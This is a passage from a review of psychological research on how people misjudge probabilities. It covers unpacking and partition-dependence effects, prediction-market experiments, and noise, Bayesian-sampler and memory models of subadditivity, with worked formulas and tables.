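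Karmarkar and Kupor argue that small probabilities make people think about why the outcome is unlikely, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than to adding. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that much of the effect has a simpler cause, which is that some people do not use the stated total. When they reanalysed the original data, most people given the separate probabilities had answered close to that total, and a minority had given extremely low answers. In their own replication, 84% of the people who read about one species mentioned the stated 58% when explaining their answers, compared with 61% of those who read about seven. The effect vanished among people who mentioned it. Some of the others had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them.

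Help with the arithmetic removed much of the error. A pie chart reduced the effect from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.23. The effect disappeared when people first used the shares of a town's residents who owned each make of car to calculate the share who owned any car. In another experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked separately about infection from a specific flea and from any type of flea. Listing the probabilities strongly lowered people's answers about the specific flea but did not change their answers about any type of flea, which suggests that some people in the original study had answered a narrower question than the researchers meant.

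These aids did not always work so well. In a scenario with 21 ways for a vitamin deficiency to harm the immune system, but no stated total, a large effect remained even with a pie chart. Some process other than misreading may therefore contribute to the effect.

These results count less against support theory than the results with untypical cases do. The theory describes how people assess evidence for themselves, and someone who averages seven printed numbers is not doing that. Ingendahl and colleagues also mention repacking, but that can only bring a list's support back to that of the general description. It therefore does not explain why the group that saw seven probabilities ended up eight points lower than the group that saw only the total and one species.

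### At least one win in a hundred tries

People also misjudge the chance that something will happen at least once over many tries, but here adding the separate chances is itself a mistake. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked people to imagine pressing a button 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize on each press.

The 100 separate chances of 1% add up to 100%, yet a prize is not certain. The wins are not exclusive events, since winning on the third press does not rule out winning on the fiftieth. For two presses, the chance of at least one prize is 1% + 1% − 0.01% = 1.99%, because simple addition counts the case of two wins twice. For 100 presses it is easier to start from the chance of never winning. Each press fails with probability 0.99, whatever happened on the others, so

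P(at least one prize) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 100% means that people will win one prize on average. Some win two or more, which makes up for the 37% who win nothing.

People overestimated this chance in two of three tests. In the first, they chose between the 100 presses and a single press of a button with a higher chance of winning. The 100 presses were the worse bet in every version, but 71 out of 100 people chose them over a 65% chance, and about half chose them over a 70% or a 75% chance. In another test, people divided 100% between winning no prize, exactly one, and two or more. They gave "no prize" 25% on average, which implies a 75% chance of at least one.

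When people simply estimated the chance of at least one prize, their average estimates did not differ reliably from the right answer. The instructions may have helped, because they ruled out 100% and the chance of winning on a single try. In pilot tests, many people had given one of those answers.

People made the opposite error when the prize was a red marble. They imagined drawing 20 times from a jar that held one red marble and 19 blue ones, returning the marble each time. The chance of drawing the red one at least once is 64%, but the average estimate was 42%, and most people preferred a single draw from a jar in which 60% of the marbles were red to the 20 draws. Tversky and Kahneman had explained such low estimates by anchoring on the small chance of a single try. Anchoring cannot explain why estimates for the button were too high.

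Yousif and Keil propose instead that people treat prizes as a limited stock that each press uses up, so that a prize must eventually appear. They call this the "reservoir fallacy". Returning the marble shows people that the jar has the same contents for every draw, which weakens this impression. They accept that other explanations are possible.

Neither error counts for or against support theory, because its rules about lists apply only to mutually exclusive cases. The theory was meant to explain why people give different probabilities to the same event, whereas winning a prize and drawing a red marble are different events that happen to have nearly the same probability. Its defenders could still cite the contrast between buttons and marbles as more evidence that how a problem is presented affects people's judgements.

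## How the list of options shapes the answer (2003 to 2013)

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that two tosses of a fair coin produce at least one head with probability 2/3. He treated three cases as equally likely: a head on the first toss, a head on the second after a tail, and no head. The right answer is 3/4, because the first case covers two of the four equally likely sequences. Ahn and Ergin's *Framing Contingencies* (2007) uses this example to show the flaw in the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns every case equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The principle's answer depends on the partition, meaning how someone divides up the possibilities. D'Alembert would have noticed the fourth case if he had been offered a bet on "a head, then a tail".

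In everyday judgement, people start by giving an equal probability to each case they happen to be considering, which psychologists call the ignorance prior. Their answers stay too close to this starting point even when they know something about the cases, a bias called partition dependence.

### The hottest day of the week

Craig Fox, who had studied the options traders, and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They asked two groups about the same event in different words. One group judged how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two cases, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, and a probability of 1/2 for each. The other group judged how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases and a probability of 1/7, or about 14%, for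 each.

The participants were American undergraduates and business students. They also judged a university's chances in a women's lacrosse league and the chance that General Motors would beat the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index, and the published figures pool all three questions. Among the 41 people given the two-case wording, 19% of answers were 1/2 and 19% matched the many-case share. Among the 53 given the many-case wording, 8% of answers were 1/2 and 49% matched the many-case share.

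To check whether the seven-case wording simply makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday. For this question, equal shares give 5/7, or 71%, with seven cases and 50% with two. Answers were also higher with the seven-case wording, averaging 72% against 61% for the two-case wording.

The wording also affected people's willingness to bet. They could take $10 for sure or a bet that paid $50 if General Motors had the best day of all 30 shares. With the two-case wording, 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% with the many-case wording. The difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test.

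Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five original studies in one survey of 603 Americans, using current names for the lacrosse team and the company.

| Event | Equal share, two-case and many-case wording | Average answer, two-case wording | Average answer, many-case wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% and 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
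| IBM has the best day of 30 shares | 50% and 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 job offers for 100 applicants | 50% and 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the lacrosse difference is reliable on only one of the two tests. The effect on the bet did not replicate. In the new survey, 21% took the bet with the two-case wording and 24% with the other, though nobody stood to win real money. The weather effects were about half their original size, while the job effect was nearly as large as before.

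The wording seems to influence how people divide up the week somewhat, but not determine it. Among those who saw the two-case question about Sunday, 34% still answered within five points of 1/7, and only 19% within five points of 1/2.

### A compromise between counting and evidence

Fox and Rottenstreich's model treats an answer as a compromise between the number of listed cases and the support for them. If n counts the cases that a person lists under each event and s is support, as in support theory, then

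odds of A against B = (n_A / n_B)^(1−λ) × (s_A / s_B)^λ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the counts drop out and the formula is support theory's ratio. At λ = 0 the evidence drops out and every listed case gets an equal share.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and someone has no reason to expect one day to be hotter than another, so the support for Sunday against the other six days is 1 to 6. With the two-case wording, the counts are 1 and 1, so the odds are (1/6)^0.5, or about 0.41, and the probability is 0.41/1.41, or 29%. Seven such judgements, one for each day, total about 203%. With the seven-case wording, the counts are 1 and 6, so the odds are (1/6)^0.5 × (1/6)^0.5 = 1/6. Each day then has a probability of 1/7, or about 14%, and the total is 100%.

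Swapping A and B inverts the odds, so the judged chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% if the person keeps the same partition in mind. The total can differ from 100% if different wordings bring different partitions to mind. In the example, 29% for Sunday from the two-case question and 86% for the other days from the seven-case question add up to 115%.

Support theory can also produce the 29%, by giving the packed days 0.41 of their full weight. It allows any weight when the number of rivals changes. In the formula above, m equally supported rivals packed into one case have a weight of m^(λ−1), so the weight must fall as m grows.

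The Norwegian television panels from the Eurovision broadcasts offer a rough test, if we assume that the songs had equal support on average. The first panel's judgements for 20 songs averaged 32.7%, which implies a λ of about 0.25. With that λ, the formula predicts an average of 31.5% for the following year's 25 songs, whereas keeping the packed weight at its first-year value gives 27.8%. The second panel's average was 31.3%. The panels were small and had different members, so the close match is partly luck.

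The weak point of the formula is n, the number of options the person has in mind. An experimenter who sees only the answers can't tell whether a small shift means that λ is high or that few people adopted the partition the wording suggested. The replication has this problem. If the wording fixed everyone's partition, the averages for Sunday would imply a λ of about 0.86, but then the two-case wording should have produced answers near 18%, not 32%.

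In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav propose that people solve conditional probability problems by dividing the possibilities into interchangeable cases, removing those that the condition excludes, counting what remains, and reporting the focal cases as a fraction of that total. Suppose a family has two children, at least one of them a girl, and people are asked for the probability that both are girls. Someone who lists the cases as "two girls, one of each, two boys" removes the two boys and answers 1/2. Someone who lists the children in order of birth is left with three cases and gives the correct answer, 1/3. As the model predicts, irrelevant information, small changes of wording and the grouping of events all altered people's answers.

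### What knowledge changes

Decision analysts often divide the possible values of an uncertain quantity into ranges and ask an expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that these probabilities are biased towards equal shares, so they depend on which ranges the analyst chooses. They propose that people start by giving every range the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

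If people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust, those who know more should adjust further. Fox and Clemen asked business students at Duke University to judge the salaries of recent graduates of their own course and of Harvard Law School. The students' estimates for the law graduates depended heavily on how finely the list divided each salary range, while their estimates for their own course depended on it much less. Students' estimates of the closing value of the Jakarta stock exchange were extremely sensitive to the number of intervals. Knowing about probability helps less than knowing about salaries, since Fox and Clemen also found the bias among leading decision analysts.

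Researchers can't tell exactly what each student knew about salaries and stock exchanges. See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) controlled what people knew by showing them a sequence of coloured shapes, in which some colours and shapes appeared more often than others, and then asking how likely each was. The answers fell between the frequencies people had seen and an equal split across the colours or shapes. People who felt surer of what they had learned were drawn less towards the equal split, except when it was especially prominent. In the formula, learning raises λ, but not all the way to 1.

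Someone who knows nothing about Jakarta could also give a range, such as 5% to 80%, instead of a single number. A wide enough range would be right under any partition. Smithson and Segale tested whether people's ranges depend on the partition in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009). Participants' lower and upper probabilities both still shifted with the partition.

The way options are listed also affects how people allocate money. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of an American liberal arts college, many of whom received financial aid themselves, divided aid between income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the amount they gave to those earning $75,000 or less depended strongly on where the brackets were drawn. No axiom determines the correct division of aid, so this is a looser kind of inconsistency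 than a probability that changes with the list.

### Prediction markets

The options traders discussed earlier each priced their bets alone, so it remained unclear whether trading would remove the error. In a prediction market, people trade tickets on events, and a ticket's price serves as the event's probability. A few well-informed traders could in principle correct everyone else's mistakes.

In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for partition dependence in four sets of data. In the laboratory, 192 people traded tickets on finance, sport and the weather. The researchers divided the range of each quantity into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one trading group and the two highest for the other.

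*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, from The Journalist's Resource, gives the prices of tickets on the temperature in Münster, Germany. A ticket on 20 to 23.9°C sold for 0.354 and one on 24°C or above for 0.496, together 0.85. The group with a single ticket on everything above 20°C priced it at 0.707. On average, the separate tickets cost 0.267 more than the merged one for finance, 0.229 more for sport and 0.149 more for the weather. If each group's three prices total 1, the Münster figures imply a λ of about 0.38, which means the prices depended slightly more on the number of options than on the evidence.

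A field experiment with 456 participants ran for several weeks during the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes one question in which some participants bet on whether the Miami Heat would win 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11, while others bet on a single range of 4 to 11. Participants also stated their own probabilities. The probabilities for the separate ranges added up to more than the probability for the combined range, by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in football.

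Competition didn't remove the error here, but each group could trade only its own list. A trader with access to both could have bought the merged Münster ticket for 70.7 cents, sold the two narrower ones for 85, and kept 14.3 cents whatever the weather. The chance of that profit should drive the prices together, but nobody in the experiment could take it. The result is strong evidence that traders who all see the same list don't correct one another, but weaker evidence about a market in which both lists are for sale.

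The other two datasets come from real markets, where nobody assigned the partitions at random. Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran 153 markets on economic statistics, and the prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities for all the intervals on offer. In 6.3 million horse starts from 1992 to 2001, bettors overrated outsiders more when fewer horses were running. A bias towards equal probabilities would have this effect, because an equal share is 1/5 in a field of five and 1/11 in a field of eleven. But small and large races also differ in other ways, and an outsider should normally have a better real chance against four rivals than against ten. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a special explanation might cover any one of their studies, but argue that no rival explanation covers all four.

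### Equal shares or forgotten cases

Unlike the availability explanation, the equal-shares explanation doesn't assume that people forget some cases. A person may have every day in mind and still give "any other day" only one share when the question groups six days together.

The two explanations make the same predictions for most unpacking experiments, so the experiments that help distinguish them are those in which people have nothing to forget. People don't need reminding that Monday is a day of the week, or that temperatures above 20°C include some above 24°C. These cases show that the effect can occur without reminders. Ahn and Ergin make the same point about Sunday, and suggest that the effect there has more to do with how prominent each day is.

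Explaining the fault-tree results requires both accounts. For a branch that started with 20 failures in 100, the formula with λ near 0.5 reproduces the 30% rise from splitting the branch, with no change in support. Equal shares for each branch also explain why adding detail under a branch hardly mattered, if people count branches and not the words inside them.

Pruning the tree changed the students' judgements more than equal shares alone can explain. The causes grouped under "all other problems" in the pruned trees had occupied four branches of the full tree. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each branch the same share would have cut the odds of those causes from 4:3 to 1:3, a quarter of their original value. The students cut them to 0.19 of that value. The formula cannot go below a quarter without a loss of support, so the students must also have overlooked causes or discounted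 them for some other reason. The mechanics cut the odds only to 0.35 of their original value, which the formula can match with λ at about 0.24 and no causes forgotten. Ahn and Ergin assume that the mechanics had overlooked the missing causes, but that assumption isn't needed to explain the figures.

### Preferences between lists

Economists usually describe a bet or an insurance policy by what it pays in each state of the world, so two policies that pay the same in every state count as the same policy, however they are worded. In Ahn and Ergin's theory, published in its final form in 2010, people instead choose between lists of events and their payoffs. Ahn and Ergin compare a health policy with a $500 deductible for "surgery" to one with a $500 deductible for "laminotomy", a back operation, and another $500 deductible for "other surgeries". The cover is the same, but a customer who had never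 thought of laminotomies may value the policies differently.

In their theory she attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E. Faced with the list E₁, …, Eₙ, she gives each event the probability

ν(Eᵢ) / [ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)],

and then chooses by expected utility in the ordinary way. Suppose her weights are 1 for surgery and 9 for no surgery, so that she thinks surgery 10% likely. If laminotomy has weight 0.5 and other surgeries 0.8, the longer list raises surgery to 1.3/10.3, or 12.6%. If she values money in proportion to its amount, a policy that pays $20,000 for any surgery is worth $2,000 to her under the short description and about $2,520 under the long one.

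The difference disappears when a customer reads both policies side by side. The theory assumes that a person comparing two lists considers every event that either one mentions, so she considers laminotomies under both and sees that the policies are equivalent. The inconsistency appears only when one person sees the policies on separate occasions, or when customers have read different brochures.

Equal shares are the special case in which every event has weight 1. Ahn and Ergin also mention a milder version, ν(E) = α × μ(E) + (1 − α), where μ is an ordinary probability. With α = 0.5 and seven equally likely days, Sunday gets 38% on the two-case list and 14% on the seven-case list. Like Fox and Rottenstreich's model, this version is a compromise between equal shares and ordinary probability, but it combines them by addition instead of multiplication.

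The theory is useful to economists because it specifies which patterns of choice these weights allow. For any one list, a person must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Across lists, if two bets differ only when an event E happens, her preference between them must not depend on what they pay otherwise, or on how the list divides the other possibilities. Ahn and Ergin adapt this condition from the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. It implies that splitting one event does not change the ratio between the weights of two others. The doctors' uneven figures for gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy appear to conflict with this, though the unevenness may be due to chance.

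The principle isn't enough by itself to guarantee that a single set of weights fits all of a person's judgements. Suppose there are four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and a person gives equal shares to the options on every list except the one that pairs "a or b" with "c or d", where she thinks "a or b" is twice as likely. Her answers on other lists imply that "a or b" has the same weight as c, c the same as b, and b the same as "c or d". The two pairs should then have equal weights, which contradicts her 2 to 1 judgement.

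Ahn and Ergin exclude such people with another axiom, which forbids cycles of this kind among simple bets on events that don't overlap. This axiom is related to support theory's product rule and has the same mixed record. In a 1999 study by Fox, judgements about basketball teams fitted the product rule very well, but judgements about cyclists did not.

Whether the extra axiom is needed depends on why lists matter. If a list reminds people of cases they had not considered, nobody can undo the effect. Once a customer has read about laminotomies, she will consider them whenever she reads a later list, so descriptions only become finer and the sure-thing principle is sufficient. If a list only makes cases prominent for a moment, an experimenter can repeatedly group and split them, so the cycles become observable and the axiom is needed.

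Ahn and Ergin hoped that choices would also reveal which events a person had failed to foresee. They call an event foreseen if mentioning it never changes what she chooses, and completely unforeseen if it carries no weight until it appears on a list. If every event is completely unforeseen, all the weights are equal and she gives each listed event an equal share. But the Sunday experiment shows that people who know the week has seven days can also give equal shares, so a choice that changes with the list can't show that someone had failed to foresee an event.

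The weights are assigned to events, however those events are described. If the incumbent is the Democratic candidate and the rest of the list is unchanged, a voter who doesn't know the incumbent's party must still give "the incumbent wins" and "the Democratic candidate wins" the same weight. Theories that start from statements instead of sets of outcomes drop this requirement.

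## Noise, sampling and memory as explanations (1999 to 2026)

Support theory and Ahn and Ergin's weights both explain the errors by how people respond to the wording of a question or the options in it. Some psychologists propose instead that people follow the rules of probability, and that the errors come from the memories and imagined examples they apply those rules to.

### Misread memories

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) gives the simplest account of this kind. It assumes that people judge an event's probability by checking remembered episodes and working out the share in which the event happened. Each time they check an episode, they have a chance d of misreading it, so that an episode with the event counts as one without it, or the other way round.

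Suppose a woman remembers 100 deaths, 20 of them from cancer, and misreads 7.5% of episodes. On average she correctly counts 18.5 of the 20 cancer deaths and wrongly adds 6 of the other 80, so she puts cancer at 24.5%. Her mistakes are random, but they don't cancel, because she has four times as many deaths to add by mistake as to leave out. In general, if the true share is P, the average estimate is

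(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d.

Estimates are therefore too high for events with probabilities below 50% and too low for those above 50%. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism.

Subadditivity follows directly. If n exclusive events have probabilities that add up to P, their average estimates add up to (1 − 2d) × P + n × d, because each estimate brings its own d. The average estimate for their disjunction is (1 − 2d) × P + d, so the parts exceed the whole by

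(n − 1) × d.

The probabilities of an event and its opposite total 1, so the estimates total (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. The model thus produces both binary complementarity and an excess that grows with the number of parts. These results don't favour it over support theory, whose ratio formula also implies both.

In the deaths example, the three parts exceeded the whole by 15 points, so 2d = 0.15 and d = 0.075. Correcting for noise at that rate gives true shares of about 12% for cancer, 17% for heart attack, 30% for other natural causes and 59% for all natural causes, so the three parts then add up to the whole.

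Adjusting d can always make the model match a single gap. But if d describes how well people read their memories, it should be similar in other tasks. The table shows the value of d that some of the earlier results require. For n exhaustive cases where nobody judged the whole, the model's total is 1 + (n − 2) × d.

| Judgements | Result | Noise rate required |
|---|---|---|
| Three natural causes of death | 15 points above the whole | 0.075 |
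| Search planners, five segments | 25 points above the whole | 0.06 |
| Search planners, five ways out | 53 points above the whole | 0.13 |
| Students, 20 Eurovision countries | Total of 554% | 0.25 |
| First television panel, 20 songs | Average of 32.7% per song | 0.31 |
| Second television panel, 25 songs | Average of 31.3% per song | 0.30 |
| Physicians, four outcomes for a heart patient | Total of 164% | 0.32 |

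The noise model fits the Eurovision results well. The first panel's rate predicts an average of 32.3% for the second panel, one percentage point too high, which is about as accurate as Fox and Rottenstreich's formula. But the rates in the table differ by a factor of five, and the highest comes from expert physicians judging a familiar kind of patient.

The physicians' figures are hard to fit with any value of d. Even if an event never happened, some episodes are misread as instances of it, so no average estimate can be lower than d. The physicians gave death in hospital 14%, so d is at most 0.14 and the four outcomes can total at most 128%, which is below the whole confidence interval for their actual total. The 14% is also an imprecise average, but the mismatch is large.

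### Fallacies as near ties

Costello and Watts also use noise to explain the conjunction and disjunction fallacies. If "A and B" is almost as likely as A, random errors will sometimes push the estimate for "A and B" above the estimate for A. Similarly, if "A or B" is only slightly more likely than the likelier of the two events, errors will sometimes push its estimate below the estimate for that event. Both fallacies should be most common when one event is unlikely, the other is likely, and the two are positively correlated, and experiments have found this pattern.

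If every question has the same noise rate, however, a fallacy can occur at most half of the time, when the two events are equally likely and chance decides their order. Costello and Watts argue that the much higher rates in the Linda problem come from the way researchers asked the question, and that studies with better controls report rates between 10% and 50%. Carlson and Yates's results for "or" are still hard to explain by noise. Their participants made an error if they ranked "A or B" below A or below B, which would happen by chance two times in three if all three were equally likely. In their second experiment, participants made the error more than two-thirds of the time in every condition.

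Costello and Watts later allowed more noise for compound statements than for single ones. On average, this can make the estimate for a conjunction higher than the estimate for one of its members, because extra noise raises a small probability more. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) quotes average judgements about Linda from a 1984 study. Suppose people's underlying probabilities are 20% that Linda is a bank teller, 91% that she is a feminist, 18% that she is both and 93% that she is at least one. Noise rates of 0.10 for single statements and 0.35 for compound ones then give the following estimates.

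| Statement | Predicted | Observed in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 83% | 83% |
| Feminist or bank teller | 63% | 60% |
| Feminist and bank teller | 40% | 36% |
| Bank teller | 26% | 26% |

The extension fits both fallacies closely, but it uses two noise rates and three unobserved beliefs to match four numbers. It is easier to test on unlikely disjunctions. Extra noise raises the average estimate of any probability below 50%, so it should make the disjunction fallacy rarer when "A or B" is unlikely.

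### Errors that should cancel

The main evidence in *Surprisingly Rational* doesn't depend on the size of d. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise adds d to each of the four estimates. Two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the extra terms cancel and the combination should average zero even though each estimate is biased. Other combinations equal zero in probability theory but have an unequal number of plus and minus signs. For example, P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) should average d, and some longer combinations should average 2d.

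In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of Irish weather events, such as "cloudy" and "frosty", together with their conjunctions and disjunctions. In the second, 66 students judged nine pairs, as well as conjunctions with a negation, such as "cold and not windy". Both groups often broke the extension rule. The conjunction fallacy appeared in 49% of cases in the first experiment and 46% in the second, and the disjunction fallacy in 51% and 40%. The table gives the average values of the combinations in points out of 100. One column gives the values for people who simply average the two events, as explained below.

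| Combination | Noise model | Averaging | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 in the first experiment, −3.90 in the second |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 0 | 3.82 |
| Four combinations with one d left over | d | 50 | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| Two combinations with two left over | 2d | 100 | 48.7 and 52.7 |

The last two rows fit the model impressively well. All four combinations with one d left over came out near 25, and both with two left over came out near 50, as the model requires if d is about 0.25. The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Costello and Watts pool the −3.90 and 3.82 from the second experiment into an average of −0.01 and count this as a success, but the model predicts zero for each combination separately. Each is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind it as independent.

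The later version with extra noise allows such deviations. If the noise rate is higher by Δd for compound statements, the first combination should average 2 × Δd × (P(A) + P(B) − 1). This is −4 points when Δd is 0.1 and the probabilities of the two events total 80%.

Costello and Watts also argue that no heuristic could make the errors cancel unless it contained the rules of probability, but averaging is a counterexample. Suppose someone thinks A is 30% likely and B 60% likely, and judges both "A and B" and "A or B" to be 45% likely, the midpoint. The first combination is then 30 + 60 − 45 − 45 = 0. If she also takes "not A" as 70% and "not B" as 40%, averaging gives 35% for "A and not B" and 65% for "B and not A". The second combination is again zero, every combination in the third row is 50, and both in the last row are 100. These results hold for any two starting probabilities.

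Pure averaging therefore predicts the right pattern at twice the observed size, and it predicts that people will commit both fallacies on almost every pair. But if the students had averaged on half the compound questions and answered the rest correctly, the combinations would average 0, 25 and 50, and each fallacy would occur about half the time. This is roughly what happened, so the weather experiments are evidence against pure averaging but not against occasional averaging.

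Students with higher estimated noise also committed more fallacies, with correlations of 0.57 for conjunctions and 0.43 for disjunctions. Costello and Watts take this as evidence that random variation causes the fallacies. However, they estimated each student's noise from the leftover amounts in the table, not from how much the student's answers varied when questions were repeated. A student who averaged more often would also have had larger leftovers and more fallacies.

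Averaging cannot explain subadditivity in lists of single causes or countries, because these contain no compound statements whose parts people could average. The noise model has the advantage of explaining both the lists and compound statements with one assumption.

### A few samples and a cautious prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain the same average estimates differently in *The Bayesian Sampler*. They propose that people judge a probability from a few examples they remember or imagine. Imagined examples matter because nobody has memories of the particular hunter the search planners were looking for.

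Suppose a visitor to a village fair wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stand. She pictures one throw, and it succeeds. Her sample has a success rate of 100%, but certainty would be a rash conclusion from one imagined throw. She therefore combines the sample with a prior, meaning what she believed about such probabilities beforehand. In the simplest case, the prior works like β extra successes and β extra failures:

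estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β),

where N is the number of examples and S the number of successes. With β = 1 and one successful throw, she estimates 2/3.

The same correction makes her judgements subadditive. From that one throw, she gives "I hit the coconut" a probability of 2/3, "I hit it and it falls" 2/3, and "I hit it and it stays up" 1/3. The two parts add up to 1, but the whole gets only 2/3, because the correction adds extra successes to each event separately.

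Averaged over many samples, the estimate is

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β),

which is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). If β is 1, the deaths example requires about 11 samples per question, while the weather judgements require two. For single events and for statements with "and" or "or", therefore, average answers cannot distinguish misread memories from a cautious use of accurate ones. The physicians' 14% is as difficult for the sampler as for the noise model.

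Zhu and colleagues argue that people give up coherence to gain accuracy. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30% and someone has two samples. If she reports the share of samples in which the event occurs, her typical error (root mean squared error) is 32 percentage points, but a prior with β = 1 reduces it to 19. For an event with a probability of 5%, the same prior increases the typical error from 15 points to 24, so the gain in accuracy depends on the event being judged.

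Under this theory, a rational person with few samples need not be subadditive. Zhu and colleagues point out that another prior, no harder to apply, gives the whole as many extra successes as its parts have in total. Someone who used it and drew the same number of samples for each question would be additive on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use the same prior for everything because real events have blurred boundaries, and it is often unclear whether a question concerns a single event or a combination.

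The sampler and the noise model differ over conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice given that it is frosty. In the noise model, people count the frosty days and the days with both frost and ice, make errors in both counts, and divide. In the sampler, they picture frosty days and estimate the chance of ice as they would any other probability. Certain combinations of conditional and simple probabilities should average zero in the noise model but not in the sampler, provided the events are strongly related.

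Zhu and colleagues tested this on 59 students at the University of Warwick, using "icy" with "frosty" (related and rare) and "normal" with "typical" (related and common). Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction that the sampler predicts. The sampler fitted 40 students best, and the noise model fitted 18 best. In another experiment, with 84 students and more loosely related weather, the combinations were close to zero and did not separate the models, but the sampler still fitted 52 students better.

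These fits used each student's average answers. For the full spread of answers, the sampler did better only if the researchers assumed that people draw 17 or fewer samples. When they allowed more, the models tied in the first experiment and the noise model fitted more students in the second. The noise model would also match the sampler's averages if people made their noisy count only among frosty days. The results favour one view of how people judge conditional probabilities, but they don't establish whether noise or a prior causes subadditivity.

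Asking people the same question repeatedly may test these explanations better. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, a conference abstract, separates the variation in people's repeated answers from their avoidance of the extremes. Random samples explain the variation, but something else, such as miscounting, must cause the avoidance. With ten samples and β = 1, the sampler's answers have a standard deviation of 13 points for an event with a probability of 50% and 8 points for one with a probability of 10%. In the 2014 noise model, people read their whole memory each time, and the variation is the same for every event. A noise model in which people first draw a sample of memories no longer makes this distinctive prediction.

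### Which examples come to mind first

Neither formula contains anything about wording, so a person who counts homicides among her memories, with or without noise, gets the same average answer for "homicide" as for "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". Zhu and colleagues accept that noise and a prior explain only the excess that comes from adding separate answers. To explain why listing the cases in a question changes a single answer, a theory has to let the listed cases influence which examples people think of.

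Dougherty and colleagues published an early memory model, MINERVA-DM, in 1999. As Costello and Watts describe it, the model stores each experience as a list of features. A question acts as a probe, and the person counts every stored item that resembles the probe closely enough. The count usually includes some similar but irrelevant items, which makes the probability estimate too high.

In a simplified version of MINERVA-DM, a question about any event also retrieves a fixed share g of the episodes in which it did not happen. The average estimate is then P + g × (1 − P), and n parts exceed their whole by (n − 1) × g, as in the noise model. But the estimates for an event and its opposite total 1 + g, rather than 1 as with noise, because both are too high. Costello and Watts therefore argue that MINERVA-DM cannot explain why the two answers total about 100%. They also argue that it cannot explain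 the disjunction fallacy, which requires an estimate that is too low.

MINERVA-DM could produce the effect of untypical lists if the list changed the probe. A probe for "asthma, the flu or some other natural cause" might resemble fewer remembered deaths than a probe for "natural causes", so the count would fall. This depends on how the modeller translates a list into features, which resemblance alone doesn't determine.

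Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) gave a more specific mechanism. In their theory, people move from one possibility to another in a chain, and a question that names a case starts the chain there. Suppose an event covers a typical case with probability 70% and an untypical one with probability 2%, and the remaining 28% belongs to a possibility outside the event. At each step, the person considers one of the other two possibilities at random. She moves to it if it is more probable than her current one. If it is less probable, she moves with a chance equal to its probability divided by that of her current possibility, and otherwise stays put.

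| Where the chain starts | Chance of being inside the event after one step | After two steps | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| Untypical case | 50% | 67% | 72% |

A person who starts from a typical case rarely moves outside the event, because she has little reason to leave such a probable possibility. If she starts from an untypical case, she always leaves it, and half of the time she ends up outside the event. If she takes only a few steps and reports the share that fell inside the event, a list of typical cases raises her answer and a list of untypical cases lowers it. Both effects fade as she takes more steps. Tarantulas and horses, or heart attacks and asthma, can therefore have opposite effects on her answer without any change in what she believes.

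This is the clearest memory-based explanation of the untypical lists. Unlike support theory, it allows unpacking to reduce an estimate, and it implies that careful thought should weaken the effect. But when Hadjichristidis and colleagues had students memorise the untypical case before answering the general question, the students' answers barely changed. A chain that starts with whatever is already in mind should have started with that case. The theory can explain this result only by assuming that a case in the question directs the search and a case in a memorised list does not.

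Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use both mechanisms, with the prior, or noise, explaining the excess when people judge the parts in separate questions, and the starting point explaining the effect of listing the parts within one question. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) developed the sampler so that each example depends on the one before it, and applied it to confidence and response times as well as probabilities.

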